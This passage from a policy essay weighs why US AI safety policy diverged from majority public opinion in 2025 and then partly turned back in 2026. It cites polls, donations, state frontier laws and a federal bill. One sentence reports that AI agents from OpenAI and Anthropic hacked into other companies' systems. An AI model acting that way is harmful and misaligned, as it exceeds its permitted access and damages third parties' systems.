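Business influence could explain why. In Gilens and Page's study, a proposal had a 16% chance of adoption when five powerful interest groups strongly opposed it and none supported it, and a 47% chance when interest groups strongly favoured it. MAGA Inc., a political committee that backs Trump, received some of its biggest individual donations of 2025 from people who run or invest in AI companies, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife together gave it $25 million. In May 2026, two-thirds of adults thought government policy would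 probably or certainly not ensure appropriate use of AI, according to the CBS News survey *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026).

The donations are weak evidence about why Trump revoked Biden's order, because he did so on the day he took office, before nearly all of that year's donations. They could have influenced later decisions, but the Senate rejected the moratorium that industry had fought for.

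A bigger problem is that American leaders did not move as a group. Most Republican governors opposed the moratorium, and states kept passing AI laws. A year after vetoing California's first frontier safety bill, Newsom signed a narrower one that required large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. New York enacted its own frontier law that December. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, despite the shift in national politics, that developers should adopt and publish such plans. The White House therefore moved away from majority opinion in 2025, but "elites" as a whole did not.

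### Leaders read a shallow public correctly

Another possibility is that politicians understood the polls better than the people who commissioned them. Voters wanted AI regulated, but very few ranked it among their main concerns, and Page and Shapiro found that policy follows opinion most closely on salient issues. Support for safety rules also shrank when pollsters mentioned that China might get ahead. A politician who gave AI polls little weight was arguably treating the issue as voters did. Because so many people trusted neither party on AI, politicians also had little risk of losing votes to the other side.

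Public inattention explains well why the White House could act against majority opinion with little political risk, but not why it chose to do so. When the public pays little attention, a president is equally free to keep safety rules or remove them, so the decision must have had another cause, such as party ideology, advisers or rivalry with China.

The argument also became weaker in 2026. Trump met the companies' executives five weeks before the midterm elections, when opposition to data centres had become a problem for Republicans. When asked whether his support for data centres could hurt the party, he said companies would make communities "happy" about them. His answer does not suggest that he feared voters much, but the White House clearly thought it needed to reassure people about AI safety. A Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17–20 September had found that 73% worried that AI companies had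 not done enough to prevent serious harm, and that 55% thought slowing AI development would be good. The accord did not slow development, and it relied on the companies to police themselves.

### Policy lagged and then turned back

Viewed over a longer period, 2025 may have been an interruption. American policymaking is slow, and Gilens and Page counted a change as adopted if it came within four years of the poll. The retreat from safety rules had lasted less than 18 months when Trump signed the June 2026 order. The accord left room for future "laws or regulations", and members of both parties were sponsoring a bill on frontier AI. The timing also fits this reading, since Quinnipiac had found growing pessimism about AI by March, before the White House changed its tone.

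But the White House kept the same tone in March and changed it only after Mythos appeared in April. The accord followed reports that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into other companies' systems. Officials may have been reacting to these events and not to public opinion, even though both gave them reason to make the same changes. If so, policy could change again once the incidents fade from the news, whatever voters want.

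Supporters of the 2026 measures also disagreed about how much the measures had achieved. Basu reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start". The Great American AI Act would have brought new federal oversight but blocked state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock considered it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so much state law. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that industry, labour and civil society groups all objected.

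Gilens and Page count a proposal as adopted only if it becomes policy within four years, and this limit can help show whether policy was only slow. In July 2023, the AI Policy Institute found that 64% of voters favoured a package of licences, safety evaluations and independent audits for AI developers. To meet the limit, Congress would have to make these compulsory by July 2027. That would be late compared with most of the changes in Gilens and Page's data, which came within two years.
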